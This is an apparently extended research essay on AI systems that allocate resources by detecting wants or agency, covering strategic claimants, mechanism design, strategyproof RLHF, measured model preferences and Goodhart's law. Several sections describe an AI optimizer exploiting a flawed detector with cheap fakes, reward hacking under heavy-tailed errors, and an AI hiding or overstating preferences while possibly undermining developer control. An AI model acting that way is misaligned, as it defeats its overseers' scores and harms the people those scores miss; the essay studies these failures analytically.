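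The post instead proposes measuring how many things a being has opinions about. A turtle cares only about lettuce and sunshine, while a person may care about politics on the other side of the world. Using this measure as a weight would reward Ann for forming opinions about more things. The post also describes it as morally neutral for a being to change its own preferences, but a strategic claimant would do this to gain resources.

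Another remedy is to rescale everyone's wants so that their best outcome rates 1 and their worst rates 0. Ann then gains nothing by wanting everything nine times as much, but she can still gain by changing the proportions. Suppose the AI chooses whichever project has the highest total:

| | Forest | Park | Stadium | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
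| Total | 1.4 | **1.6** | 1.5 | 0 |
| Ann, once she hates every compromise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New total | **1.4** | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 |

Ann gets her forest by turning into a fanatic. She has told no lies, and the detector has measured her correctly both times.

The AI could ignore intensity and give every claimant an equal budget. Ann could then turn her 50% of the resources into 90% by becoming nine copies, who would hold nine of the ten budgets. This helps her if all nine want the forest, because they can spend the whole 90% on it. If each copy instead wants a comfortable life for itself, the original Ann has only 10% to spend on hers. Equal budgets therefore reward copying mainly among claimants who are devoted to a cause.

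Designers could make copies divide the original's budget, so that nine copies get a ninth each. This removes the gain from copying, but after twenty years the copies may differ as much as siblings do, and each would still have only a ninth of a person's claim. The designers must also decide what counts as a copy, because if a child gets a full budget, a digital mind can make slightly altered copies and call them children.

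Giving less weight to minds that closely resemble others would avoid the need to trace anyone's history. But the members of a close-knit religious order would then count for less than a group of eccentrics, and Ann could get around the rule by giving her copies superficial differences. Counting only beings who existed before a fixed date blocks later copies, but it disadvantages Ella, and anyone who hears about the date in advance has a reason to copy themselves before it.

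### What the theorems of mechanism design assume

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules which work even when people try to exploit them. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting their wants, whatever the others report. The best-known result about such rules is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s. It assumes that:

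- a fixed group of voters each submit a ranking of the outcomes;
- a voter may have any ranking at all;
- the rule picks one winner, without using chance;
- at least three different outcomes can win.

Under these conditions, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's favourite always wins. Under any other rule, a voter can sometimes get an outcome they prefer by misreporting their preferences.

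Mind reading doesn't get around the theorem if voters can edit their wants. Ann can sincerely adopt whatever false ranking she would have submitted. The rule then picks the same winner as it would have after the lie, so by her original wants she gains just as much, apart from any downside of the change itself. By the same reasoning, if a rule is strategyproof, editing her wants can't benefit her by her original wants, because it achieves only what a lie would have. But this protection fails if she judges the result by the wants she will have afterwards, since she can then choose whichever wants the rule will satisfy best.

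Claimants can gain by copying themselves under some rules that are strategyproof, meaning that no one in a fixed group gains by misreporting their wants. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, but Ann wins it if she has enough copies. Giving everything to one claimant chosen at random is also strategyproof, but if Ann has nine copies and there is one Ben, the chance that one of Ann's copies is chosen is 90%.

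The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism avoids dictatorship by using money. Everybody reports what each outcome is worth to them, the organizer picks the outcome $o^*$ with the highest total value, and each person $i$ pays for the loss that their presence causes the others:

$$p_i = \max_o \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o) \;-\; \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(o^*),$$

where $v_j(o)$ is the value that person $j$ reports for outcome $o$. Suppose a forest is worth 30 to Ann and a stadium is worth 20 to Ben, and neither cares about the other's project. The organizer plants the forest and Ann pays 20, since that is what Ben would have got without her. Claiming that it was worth 300 would change nothing. If Ben claimed 40, he would get the stadium but pay 30 for something worth 20 to him. Honesty is therefore best for both.

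This result assumes that people can pay, which an octopus cannot, that a unit of money is worth the same to each person whatever the outcome, and that nobody colludes. The mechanism also takes the list of people and their values as given. If Ben edits himself until the stadium really is worth 40 to him, he pays 30 and gains 10 by his new wants but loses 10 by his old ones. The designers then have to decide which version of a person to serve, a question that Carroll and colleagues raised.

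Copying defeats the mechanism more directly. Suppose Ben becomes three copies, each of whom values the stadium at 20 and says so honestly. Their total of 60 beats Ann's 30, so they get the stadium. If any one copy were absent, the other two would still win with 40, so no single copy makes Ann worse off, and all three pay nothing.

### The price of truthful feedback

Developers already train AI systems on many people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people called labellers compare pairs of outputs and the developer trains the system to produce what the labellers favour. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied mathematically what happens when labellers give false comparisons to steer the result towards their own interests. They assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum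 of known features of the outcome, and that the labellers represent the population the system is meant to serve.

Under one existing method, a single strategic labeller can provably reduce average welfare almost to zero in the worst case, even though a nearly ideal result was possible. In one example, a labeller who disagrees with everyone else exaggerates her concern for a feature that nobody cares about, including her.

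Making the method strategyproof has a cost of its own. If there are $k$ labellers, $\hat\pi$ is the policy that a strategyproof method produces and $\pi^*$ is the best possible one, then in the worst case

$$\frac{W(\hat\pi)}{W(\pi^*)} \le \frac{1}{k},$$

where $W$ is average welfare. With ten labellers, the guarantee can't be better than a tenth of the achievable welfare. The proof converts the training problem into an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. A strategyproof method must either obey one labeller, whose interests may oppose everyone else's, or always choose between the same two actions, which may both be nearly worthless. More data doesn't help.

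Kleine Buening and colleagues then weaken the requirement and propose a method that limits the gain from lying without removing it entirely:

1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much weight they give each feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across labellers.
3. Judge every policy by the least favourable medians within the margins of error, and choose the policy that does best.

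Choosing the median of the amounts people say they want makes exaggeration useless. Suppose five people want to give a hospital 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9 units. If the person who wants 9 claims to want 1,000, the average rises from 5.4 to 203.6, but the median stays at 5.

With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons from each labeller, the method's shortfall from the best policy is at most roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

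ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Extra labellers shrink the first term but increase the second, so $n$ has to grow faster than $k^2$ for the bound to approach zero. With eight billion people, $k^2$ is about $6 \times 10^{19}$ comparisons each. The bound is only an upper limit, so fewer might suffice in practice, but it provides no useful assurance at that scale.

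The guarantee also requires that the system can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. An AI that divides a fixed stock of resources can't do this, since more land for forests means less for something else. Using a median also doesn't protect against copying. If the person who wants 9 units for the hospital makes four copies of herself, five of the nine votes are for 9 units, so the median becomes 9.

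### A council of people who care about one another

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving* tries to combine people's opinions about who should count. In the earlier example with two humans and two chickens, Alice would give each human 10/22 of the steering power, and Bob would give everyone a quarter. The essay's author lets Alice hold a share $a$ and Bob a share $b$ of the power to decide, and looks for the point at which the power Alice passes to Bob equals the power he passes to her:

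$$\tfrac{10}{22}\,a = \tfrac{1}{4}\,b, \qquad a + b = 1.$$

This gives $a = 11/31$ and $b = 20/31$. Alice and Bob then each distribute their share according to their own opinion. Each human ends up with 10/31 of the steering power, about 32%, and each chicken with 11/62, about 18%. Alice alone would have given each chicken 4.5%, and Bob alone would have given each chicken 25%.

The author likes this balance because nobody has to push harder than anyone else for the rights of others. But Bob's share is nearly twice Alice's because he gives her a smaller fraction of his power than she gives him of hers. If he edited himself to give her only 1%, his share would rise from 65% to 98%, and if he gave her nothing, it would rise to 100%.

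The calculation also assumes that only Alice and Bob sit on the council. The chickens in this example care only about chickens. If they joined, they would receive power and never give any back, so the flows would balance only when the chickens had all of it. Beings who give nothing away also do well without a council. Under Bob's plan, Alice, Bob and the two chickens each start with 25%, but Alice and Bob each spend a tenth of their share on the chickens and a tenth on their house. Each chicken ends up with 27.5% and each human with 20%.

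One possible fix is to admit only members whose code shows that they give others a say. The author thinks intelligent members could get around this by giving power to whoever they predict will do what the members already wanted.

The next repair weights members by how much power they would give to others, and lets them use that weight only on others. The chickens' weight falls to zero, while Alice gets 12/22 and Bob 3/4 before the weights are scaled to add up to one. This works until Carol and Dean, who consider only each other to be patients, join. Each gives power to somebody else, so both count as generous. But if anyone outside the pair cares about either of them, power flows in and never leaves. If 1% of the others' power passes to the pair in each round, the others have 37% of it left after 100 rounds and 0.004% after 1,000. Banning closed groups wouldn't help much, because Carol and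 Dean could give outsiders a token amount.

The author also considers letting each member in turn push the current shares towards their own ideal. The result then depends on who goes first, and members who already agree with the current shares can use their influence to pursue their private wants instead.

The essay finally suggests building the council up from small groups. Alice and Bob form one with starting votes of 8/19 and 11/19 and reach the same balance as before. Since their group still cares about outsiders, it can merge with others. Carol and Dean can also form a stable group, but it can't usefully join a larger one. The final council is the largest group these mergers produce. Those left out may still receive power from the council but have no say in how it divides it.

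This seems better than letting Carol and Dean absorb everything, but it is only a sketch. A nearly closed group that gives outsiders 1% still has a strong advantage once admitted. Babies and chickens are excluded along with Carol and Dean, because membership requires caring about others' agency, which they can't do.

### Measured preferences of AI systems

AI systems would be unusual claimants, since their developers can retrain them and run any number of copies. No one knows whether current language models have wants that matter morally, but researchers can measure whether the models' choices are consistent.

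Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, gave 20 models pairs of tasks and had them start on whichever they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. Nearly all preferred abstract, reflective questions to questions that people had asked. The researchers had derived the abstract questions from what models write when left free. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user wouldn't want to hear.

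More capable models were less likely to choose in circles, such as picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Part of this trend may come from weaker models favouring whichever option appears in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues excluded models that did this strongly, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer significant for tasks from various occupations.

A model's account of its preferences can differ from its choices. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked four models to diagnose patients or defer the decision. From each model's decisions and its estimates of how likely the illness was, they inferred the penalties it assigned to a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. These inferred penalties matched 61–82% of the decisions, while the penalties that the models reported when asked in general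 terms matched only 24–58%. The comparison somewhat favors the inferred penalties, because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions. Adding a probability of illness to the prompt also changed the inferred penalties, so the models' choices didn't reveal one fixed set of wants.

The gap between the values models state and the values their choices imply depends heavily on how researchers ask. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in moral dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also answer this way in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of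 them. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to have a preference when it has hardly any.

Even the "revealed" choices in such studies are often hypothetical. Wang and colleagues make this criticism of *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares models' general principles with their decisions in concrete scenarios. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) tests more narrowly whether models keep to a decision once the prompt names the values behind each option. Larger models and those with more alignment training generally kept to their decisions more often.

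A model may also rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The rankings they fitted predicted 94% of further choices. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in 76.8% of comparisons, so the judges could detect extra effort. If a wants detector relied on the rankings, resources might go to outcomes that make no difference to how the models act.

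Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes rewarding AIs for good behaviour with things that are easy to provide, such as a high score. A developer would offer an AI either a guaranteed reward or, say, a 99% chance of whichever easily provided thing it wants most, and adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI had no preference between the two. The AI would then receive that reward as long as nobody caught it undermining the developer's control. The hope is that satisfying these wants gives an AI less reason to rebel and more reason to admit what it wants.

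Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle is probably finding out what these wants are. An AI might hide them because it doubts that the developer will pay, or because it fears the developer will trust it less if it admits to an unintended want. When Redwood tried the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model mostly denied having such preferences. In one of two trials it reluctantly chose a charity donation, and in the other it refused to choose. These two conversations can't establish whether the model was hiding anything.

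An AI might also overstate its wants. What it receives depends on what it is willing to accept, so an AI that understands the procedure has a reason to turn down adequate offers. This incentive is limited if its actual wants take few resources to satisfy, because receiving more soon adds nothing. The incentive has no such limit under a rule that divides resources in proportion to detected wants.

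Under a proportional rule, companies would have a reason to train AIs to want things intensely, especially things that benefit the company. DeTure's study suggests that training already influences whether models deny having preferences, and companies could presumably also train them to show strong ones. The models wouldn't need to lie or even understand the rule. A company could intensify one model's wants and then run a million copies of it, using both of the methods that won Ann 90%.

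## How reliable the detector must be when its output is maximized

An obvious response to these failures is to build a more accurate detector. The accuracy it needs depends on how many arrangements of matter the optimizer can try. Suppose one in a million arrangements is a fake that the detector accepts. An optimizer that searches ten million will find about ten fakes on average, and its chance of finding none is about 1 in 22,000.

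If engineers made the detector a hundred times more accurate, an optimizer searching at random would have to search a hundred times as long to find as many fakes. A search that builds on its best results so far, like the one Nguyen and colleagues used on image classifiers, finds rare errors much faster.

### Low average error and a large loss

A short calculation shows when a low average error does guarantee a good outcome. Suppose the AI chooses one plan from a fixed list. Testers have drawn plans at random from the same list and compared the detector's score for each with the plan's true value. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average size of the error and $p$ the probability of drawing the plan that turns up least often. The AI then picks the plan with the highest score. Its loss, meaning the amount by which that plan's true value falls short of the best plan's, satisfies

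$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{p}.$$

The AI chooses a worse plan only if the detector overrates that plan, underrates the best one, or both. These two errors must add up to at least the loss. Each has a weight of at least $p$ in the average error, so the average is at least $p$ times the loss.

With 1,000 equally likely plans and an average error of 0.0001, the loss can't exceed 0.1. With a billion equally likely plans, the same guarantee requires an average error of at most $10^{-10}$.

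No average error above zero is low enough to guarantee that the detector's highest-scoring plan is a good one. Suppose true values run from 0 to 1, and a worthless plan turns up once in a billion random draws of plans. Giving that plan a score of 1 adds only a billionth to the detector's average error. But if every other plan scores below 1, an AI that maximizes the score will choose it.

The guarantee therefore requires tests that cover everything the AI could choose, and an average error much smaller than the probability of the rarest case. Neither is realistic for a detector of physical agents. Yudkowsky's small black-and-white image has $2^{65{,}536}$ possible forms, and a cubic metre of matter has far more.

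### Score per unit of resource

Finding a fake is only half of what an optimizer needs, because it also has to be worth building. Suppose the score is a sum, the AI gets credit for new entities, and its budget is $B$ units of resource. If an entity costs $c$ units and adds $s$ to the score, the whole budget buys $B/c$ of them and earns $Bs/c$. The optimizer therefore buys whatever has the highest $s/c$. For the AI to spend its budget on real patients, every fake $f$ that it could build must satisfy

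$$\frac{s_f}{c_f} < \max_r \frac{s_r}{c_r},$$

where $r$ ranges over the real patients.

Some invented numbers illustrate how demanding this is. Suppose a fake takes 1 unit of resources to build and scores 0.9, while satisfying a person takes 1,000 units and scores 1. With a million units, the AI can satisfy 1,000 people for a score of 1,000, or build a million fakes for a score of 900,000. It will choose people only if each fake scores below 0.001. A detector that gave the fake 0.01 would seem excellent to a biologist, but an optimizer would still score ten times as much from fakes as from people. If somebody then worked out how to build the fake with a tenth of a unit, its score would have to fall below 0.0001, so a detector that had met the condition could now fail it without having changed.

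Each further gain in a person's satisfaction usually takes more resources than the last, so an optimizer may help people a little before it switches to fakes. Suppose 10 units of food would raise Ann's satisfaction from −0.5 to 0.3, and another 990 units would raise it from 0.3 to 1. Each of the first 10 units earns a reward of 0.08, and each later unit earns about 0.0007. If the best fake earns 0.001 per unit, the AI will give Ann the first 10 units and use everything else for fakes. But if it earns 0.9, Ann won't get any food.

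Patients whom the detector misses require a matching condition. Under the plain sum, the AI earns nothing for helping them, so they get resources only by accident. If the detector registers Cora but gives her a hundredth of her proper weight, the AI will treat her and Ann alike only if helping Cora takes a hundredth of the resources that helping Ann does.

If a score rewards hiding people, designers also need every way of hiding a patient to raise the score less per unit of resource than the best way of helping her. In the earlier example, the average rose by 0.23 whether the AI brought Cora up to 0.9 or made the detector lose her. If helping her takes 100 units, the detector is good enough only if making it lose her takes at least 100. If a sedative that takes 1 unit can make the detector lose her, it falls far short of this requirement.

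An accuracy rate doesn't include any costs, so it can't show whether a detector meets either condition.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) builds on an earlier list by Garrabrant and describes four ways that optimizing a proxy can stop it from tracking the goal. These call for different remedies.

Regressional Goodhart happens when the proxy equals the goal plus some random error. Suppose an AI ranks a million designs for a digital mind by how satisfied the detector reports each one to be. The top-ranked design probably is unusually satisfied, but random error probably also inflated its score. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this happens with any inexact proxy. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, because the top-ranked design is usually still a good choice.

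Extremal Goodhart happens when optimization leaves the range in which the proxy worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than its makers planned for. Among animals, self-correcting movement may be a reliable sign of agency, but an optimizer could build a machine with a thousand times as much of it as any animal and nothing else going on inside. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says the regressional and extremal forms differ in the way interpolation and extrapolation do. It describes the extremal form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the system becomes more powerful.

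In causal Goodhart, somebody changes the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' grades raises them without teaching the pupils anything. A certain brain signal might normally appear when people get what they want. An AI that produced the signal with an electrode would raise the detector's reading without giving anyone what they wanted. A biologist who only looked for animals with the signal wouldn't have this problem.

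Adversarial Goodhart involves someone else with their own goals. According to a story that may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it, which left India with more cobras than before. A company would be doing much the same if it mass-produced AI systems with intense wants so that a detector would direct resources to them.

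*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024) objects that the adversarial form doesn't belong on this list, because an adversary has to work through one of the other three. It proposes separating the weakness in the proxy from whether anyone exploits it on purpose. This criticism is fair, since a company's mass-produced claimants and an AI's fakes might exploit the same flaw in a detector, and repairing the flaw would stop both. But designers should estimate the danger differently when there is an adversary, because they can no longer treat errors as random.

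### How much of a high score is real

For the regressional form, one can calculate how much of a high score is real. Let the score be $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is the true value and $\xi$ is the error, and suppose both follow bell curves centred on zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that when an optimizer accepts only candidates that score above a high threshold $m$, their expected true value is approximately

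$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

Here $a$ is the variance of the true values (a measure of how widely they spread), $b$ is the variance of the errors, and $c$ is their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. If they are independent, $c$ is zero and the fraction is $a/(a+b)$. With a variance of 4 for the true values and 1 for the errors, 80% of a high score then comes from the true value, however high the score gets.

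Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, even though the correlation between score and true value among the accepted candidates falls towards zero. Candidates above a very high threshold all have nearly the same score, so the small differences are little help in picking the best one. The group still improves as the threshold rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the errors are less varied than the true values, which guarantees a positive fraction. If the errors are more varied and tend to be highest where the true value is low, the fraction can be negative. With $a = 1$, $b = 4$ and $c = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25, so a higher score means a worse outcome.

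Bell curves also make extreme errors very rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimizing too hard is useless or harmful depends critically on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger (the tail of the error's distribution).

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, for which extreme values are relatively common. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $x$ shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the probability of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x$ above 1. One candidate in a million then has an error above 100, while practically none has a true value anywhere near 100. Almost every candidate that scores above 100 therefore has an ordinary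 true value and an enormous error.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are independent of the true values and have sufficiently heavier tails, the expected true value of the accepted candidates falls back to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, because the optimizer does no worse than choosing at random. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true values have no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

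Developers of language models often try to contain such errors by penalizing a model for departing from its original behaviour. They measure the departure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities of the model's outputs before and after training. Kwa and colleagues show that this can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed. The model can behave almost exactly as before, except that with probability $c/t$ it produces an output with a reward above $t$. This adds at least roughly $c$ to its average reward, however large $c$ is. As $t$ grows, such outputs become rare enough that the measured departure shrinks towards zero.

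In the schematic score, no agent can contribute more than its weight, which limits the error from any single fake. But the total error has no limit, because the AI can keep adding fakes as long as it has the resources to make them. Designers could cap the total at the equivalent of ten billion satisfied people. The AI would then have no reason to help anybody beyond that number, and it could reach the cap with ten billion fakes.

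### When errors depend on true values

The encouraging result about light tails requires the proxy's errors to be independent of true value. It is not enough for the errors to be light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that meets only this weaker condition. It is exactly right about every candidate except the mediocre ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. Its errors on those follow a bell curve centered on zero. Mediocre candidates with large positive errors receive nearly all the highest scores, so the winner's true value stops improving. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of that value as 0. It seems to be 1, the top of the mediocre range, but the value stops improving in either case.

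In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is smallest. The expected true value is 1 before any optimization. With one choice of parameters, it falls to about 0.01 among candidates that score above 10 and to about 0.0001 among those that score above 100. Within this family of errors, the true value falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so making extreme errors rarer does not always help.

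A detector used as a reward would probably have dependent errors of this harmful kind. Fakes use land and energy that could have gone to real patients, so real patients would tend to have very little in the worlds whose scores are most inflated.

Evidence about the tails of real proxies is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which developers use to score the outputs of language models. They used one sample of 30,000 random sequences of text fragments and another of 16,000 sequences generated by a language model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, and a targeted search for high-reward sequences found none extreme enough to cause the catastrophic form. But there are more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so the search could have missed extreme ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) nonetheless reports that optimizing outputs too hard for such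 models' scores reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models' errors depend on the true value.

### What happens to whatever the score omits

A detector can also be accurate about everything it measures but omit something people value. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several features that people value. The AI's score rises with some of these features and doesn't depend on the rest. They prove that if such an AI settles on a final state, every unscored feature is at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the AI could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a scored feature, and improve its score.

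Neth notes in *Against Proxy Optimization* that a feature in this model can be one person's well-being. The theorem therefore applies directly to a patient the detector misses. The AI would have another use for everything she has, so it would not leave her alone. The theorem also applies to part of a person's life. If a wants detector measures comfort but not friendship, the AI will give up people's friendships wherever that frees resources for more comfort.

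Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a world in which the squares of four features can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the features are the well-being levels of Ann, Ben, Cora and Ella, and none can go below 0. The highest possible total is 20, with each person at 5. If the detector registers only Ann and Ben, the AI raises them to about 7.1 each and lowers Cora and Ella to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

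Whether the AI has made things worse overall depends on where they started. If all four began at 4.5, the total has fallen from 18. If all four began at 3, it has risen from 12, although Cora and Ella have lost everything.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under a condition called compactness, optimizing any incomplete score eventually makes the world arbitrarily bad, provided that an ignored feature can fall far enough. Compactness roughly means that for any level of overall value, the achievable states at least that good form a bounded region. Neth objects that the ignored features may not be able to fall far enough, as when everyone starts at 3 and nobody can go below 0. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every view that limits how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly fail on such views too.

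Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some ignored feature is now above its minimum and every achievable world with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, an AI that fully optimizes the incomplete score leaves the world worse than if it had done nothing. The condition holds when all four people start at 4.5, for a total of 18, because with Cora at 0 the other three can't total more than 17.3. Neth argues for a related, weaker condition by imagining the features as people bargaining over resources, and suggests that a good settlement wouldn't leave everyone who lacked a representative with nothing.

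That argument works especially well here, since the missed patients would be actual individuals with no representative. But if the detector missed only one person among eight billion, a supporter of the total view could reject Actual Balance, because the gains to everyone else might outweigh her ruin. Actual Balance is much more plausible if the detector misses all octopuses or every digital mind.

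Neth also defines the ideal proxy loss as the gap between the best achievable outcome and what the proxy produces. In the example, it is 20 minus 14.1, or about 5.9. It would therefore be worth giving up as much as 5.9 units of well-being to find Cora and Ella before switching on the AI, if finding them were enough to correct the score.

These theorems describe where optimization ends up, not how long it takes. Neth adds that the model leaves out opponents and outside events, which could interrupt the optimization before the ignored features reach their minimum. This is weak reassurance about a powerful AI, because designers would be relying on its inability to control those opponents and events.

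### Only what the optimizer can reach and afford

One could reply that it is absurd to require the detector to be reliable on every possible arrangement of matter. It only has to be reliable on arrangements that the optimizer can find and has the resources to produce, because a fake outside that set does no damage.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives some support to this reply. An untrained robot will fall over and lie there whatever its reward is, while a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. A coding assistant that acted at random would be unlikely to cause a disaster on an electricity grid, because nobody would accept its changes unless it were quite competent. The same faulty detector could therefore be harmless with a weak optimizer but disastrous with a strong one.

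Limiting the search may not sacrifice much. If the true values of real options follow a bell curve, the best of 100,000 is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above average, compared with about 5.2 for the best of ten million. An AI that considers only 100,000 would therefore give up less than a fifth of the benefit while searching a hundredth as many candidates. But if one candidate in a million is a fake that the detector accepts, the AI would still have about a 10% chance of finding one. That is far too high a risk of losing everything, so a real limit would have to be stricter.

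It is hard to make fakes take too many resources to be worthwhile, because any examination designers require before an entity counts would apply to real people too. In the earlier example, the fake takes 1 unit of resources and scores 0.9, while satisfying a person takes 1,000 units and scores 1. If the examination takes another 1,000 units, the fake earns 0.9 for 1,001 units and the person earns 1 for 2,000, so the optimizer still favors the fake. It would favor people only if the examination took more than about 9,000 units, nine times as much as satisfying a person.

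A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows in advance what a powerful optimizer can reach. As *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* observes, the appeal of superintelligence is that it could do things people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer. Designers who can't foresee the cure probably can't list the fakes the same search might find. Cleverer training of the detector can't make up for this alone, because a score learned from people's judgments can't contain more information about true values than those judgments do.

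Experience with weaker systems might not help much. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* warns that the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their proxy on purpose, and that its measurements may not hold for models that are.

The reply still seems right about the standard. But it makes reliability depend on both the detector and the optimizer, so a claim that a detector is reliable means little unless it specifies how large a search and budget the detector can withstand. An AI can also make itself more capable, for instance by spending part of its budget on more computers. Designers would therefore have to limit how capable the AI could become, as well as what it can do when they switch it on.

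## Structural definitions compared with learned classifiers

Designers could build an agency detector by training a classifier on examples people have labelled. They could also have a computer apply a structural definition, a mathematical statement of what agency is, such as those of Kenton and colleagues or MacDermott and colleagues. Suppose two equally capable AIs with equal budgets each maximize a score, one from a classifier and the other from a definition. Which AI would produce a world with more of what the designers wanted?

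An AI that maximizes a learned classifier's output can build things that the classifier mistakes for agents. If the reward is instead calculated exactly from a structural definition, everything the AI is rewarded for satisfies the definition, but the AI may satisfy it with trivial agents. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' measure adds up over decisions, so a switch that makes a million correct choices a second would get an enormous score. The case for definitions therefore depends on finding one for which even the agents that are easiest to build are worth having.

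### The argument for a definition

Wentworth (2022), in *Why Agent Foundations?*, begins with an AI that learns from people's labels of "good" and "bad". Such an AI might build a world that looks wonderful with no living people in it, because even happy people sometimes look unhappy. Wentworth thinks researchers should instead look for the "True Name" of each concept they rely on, meaning a mathematical formulation that still works when somebody optimizes it very hard. Applied to an agency detector, the argument needs four premises:

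1. Optimizing a proxy goes badly wrong only if the proxy is far from its target somewhere.
2. For some concepts, people have found formulations that stay close to the target everywhere.
3. Agency is one of these concepts.
4. A computer can apply the formulation to the physical world without losing that closeness.

Wentworth supports the first premise with a short proof. Suppose the score never differs from the true value by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss is at most the error on the chosen plan plus the error on the best one, so

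$$\text{loss} \le 2\varepsilon.$$

If the proxy's error never exceeds 0.01, the plan the AI picks is at most 0.02 worse than the best one, whether it compares ten plans or a trillion. This limit on the worst-case error is much harder to meet than a low average error. Wentworth concludes that a proxy can be slightly inaccurate but must stay nearly right in situations unlike those in which people tested it.

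For the second premise, Wentworth imagines engineers who don't want a secure device to leak information through its radio emissions. They design it so that the emissions have zero correlation with the signals inside, but an eavesdropper recovers information with more advanced statistics. For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and the device emits its square. The correlation is zero, but anyone who receives a 0 knows the signal was 0. The emission carries 0.92 bits of information about the signal. If the engineers instead make the mutual information between the emissions and the signals zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the signals from the emissions.

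One reader objected that even this can fail. Suppose the device's secret key is a random bit, its electricity use is another random bit, and it emits a 1 whenever the two differ. Neither the emission nor the electricity use alone carries any information about the key, but somebody who measures both can work it out. The mathematics of mutual information is correct here, but the engineers applied it to too few variables. Definitions of agency have the same weakness, because somebody has to choose which variables to apply them to.

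Another reader pointed out that no finite set of measurements can confirm that mutual information is zero. If two unrelated fair coins both happen to land heads, heads, tails, they will seem related. Wentworth replied that people can still design systems with practically no mutual information, just as programmers avoid infinite loops although no program can tell in general whether another program will stop. The reader answered that programmers can read the code, whereas anyone studying a physical system has only limited observations. Wentworth's reply seems right about a device that engineers design, but an agency detector would have to assess whatever the AI builds.

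The example also differs from an agency score because the engineers push mutual information down to zero, where an eavesdropper has nothing to exploit, while an AI would push an agency score as high as it could. A definition that correctly separates people from rocks might still give its highest values to something like the switch.

### Whether agency has such a definition

Wentworth's evidence for the third premise is mainly historical. Force, temperature and probability were once vague intuitions, and people eventually found formulations that work far beyond everyday experience. Relations between concepts helped to confirm these formulations. For example, physicists trust their definition of force partly because it fits so well with mass and acceleration. Wentworth proposes that researchers test any candidate formulation in a similar way, by showing through both proof and experiment that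 whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

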